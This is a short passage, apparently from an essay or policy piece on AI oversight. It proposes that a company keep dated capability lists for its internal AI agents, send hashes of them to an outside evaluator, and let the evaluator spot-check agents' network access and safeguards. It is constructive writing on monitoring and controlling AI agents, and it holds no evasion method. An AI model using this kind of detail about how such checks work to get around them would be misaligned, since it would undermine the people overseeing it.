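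An ongoing version would be more useful. The company could keep a dated capability list for every internal agent above some level of ability, and send an outside evaluator a hash of each list whenever it changes. The evaluator could then pick a few agents at random, ask for their lists, and test the network connections and safeguards directly on the machines. This would not require anyone to publish information about an unreleased model.
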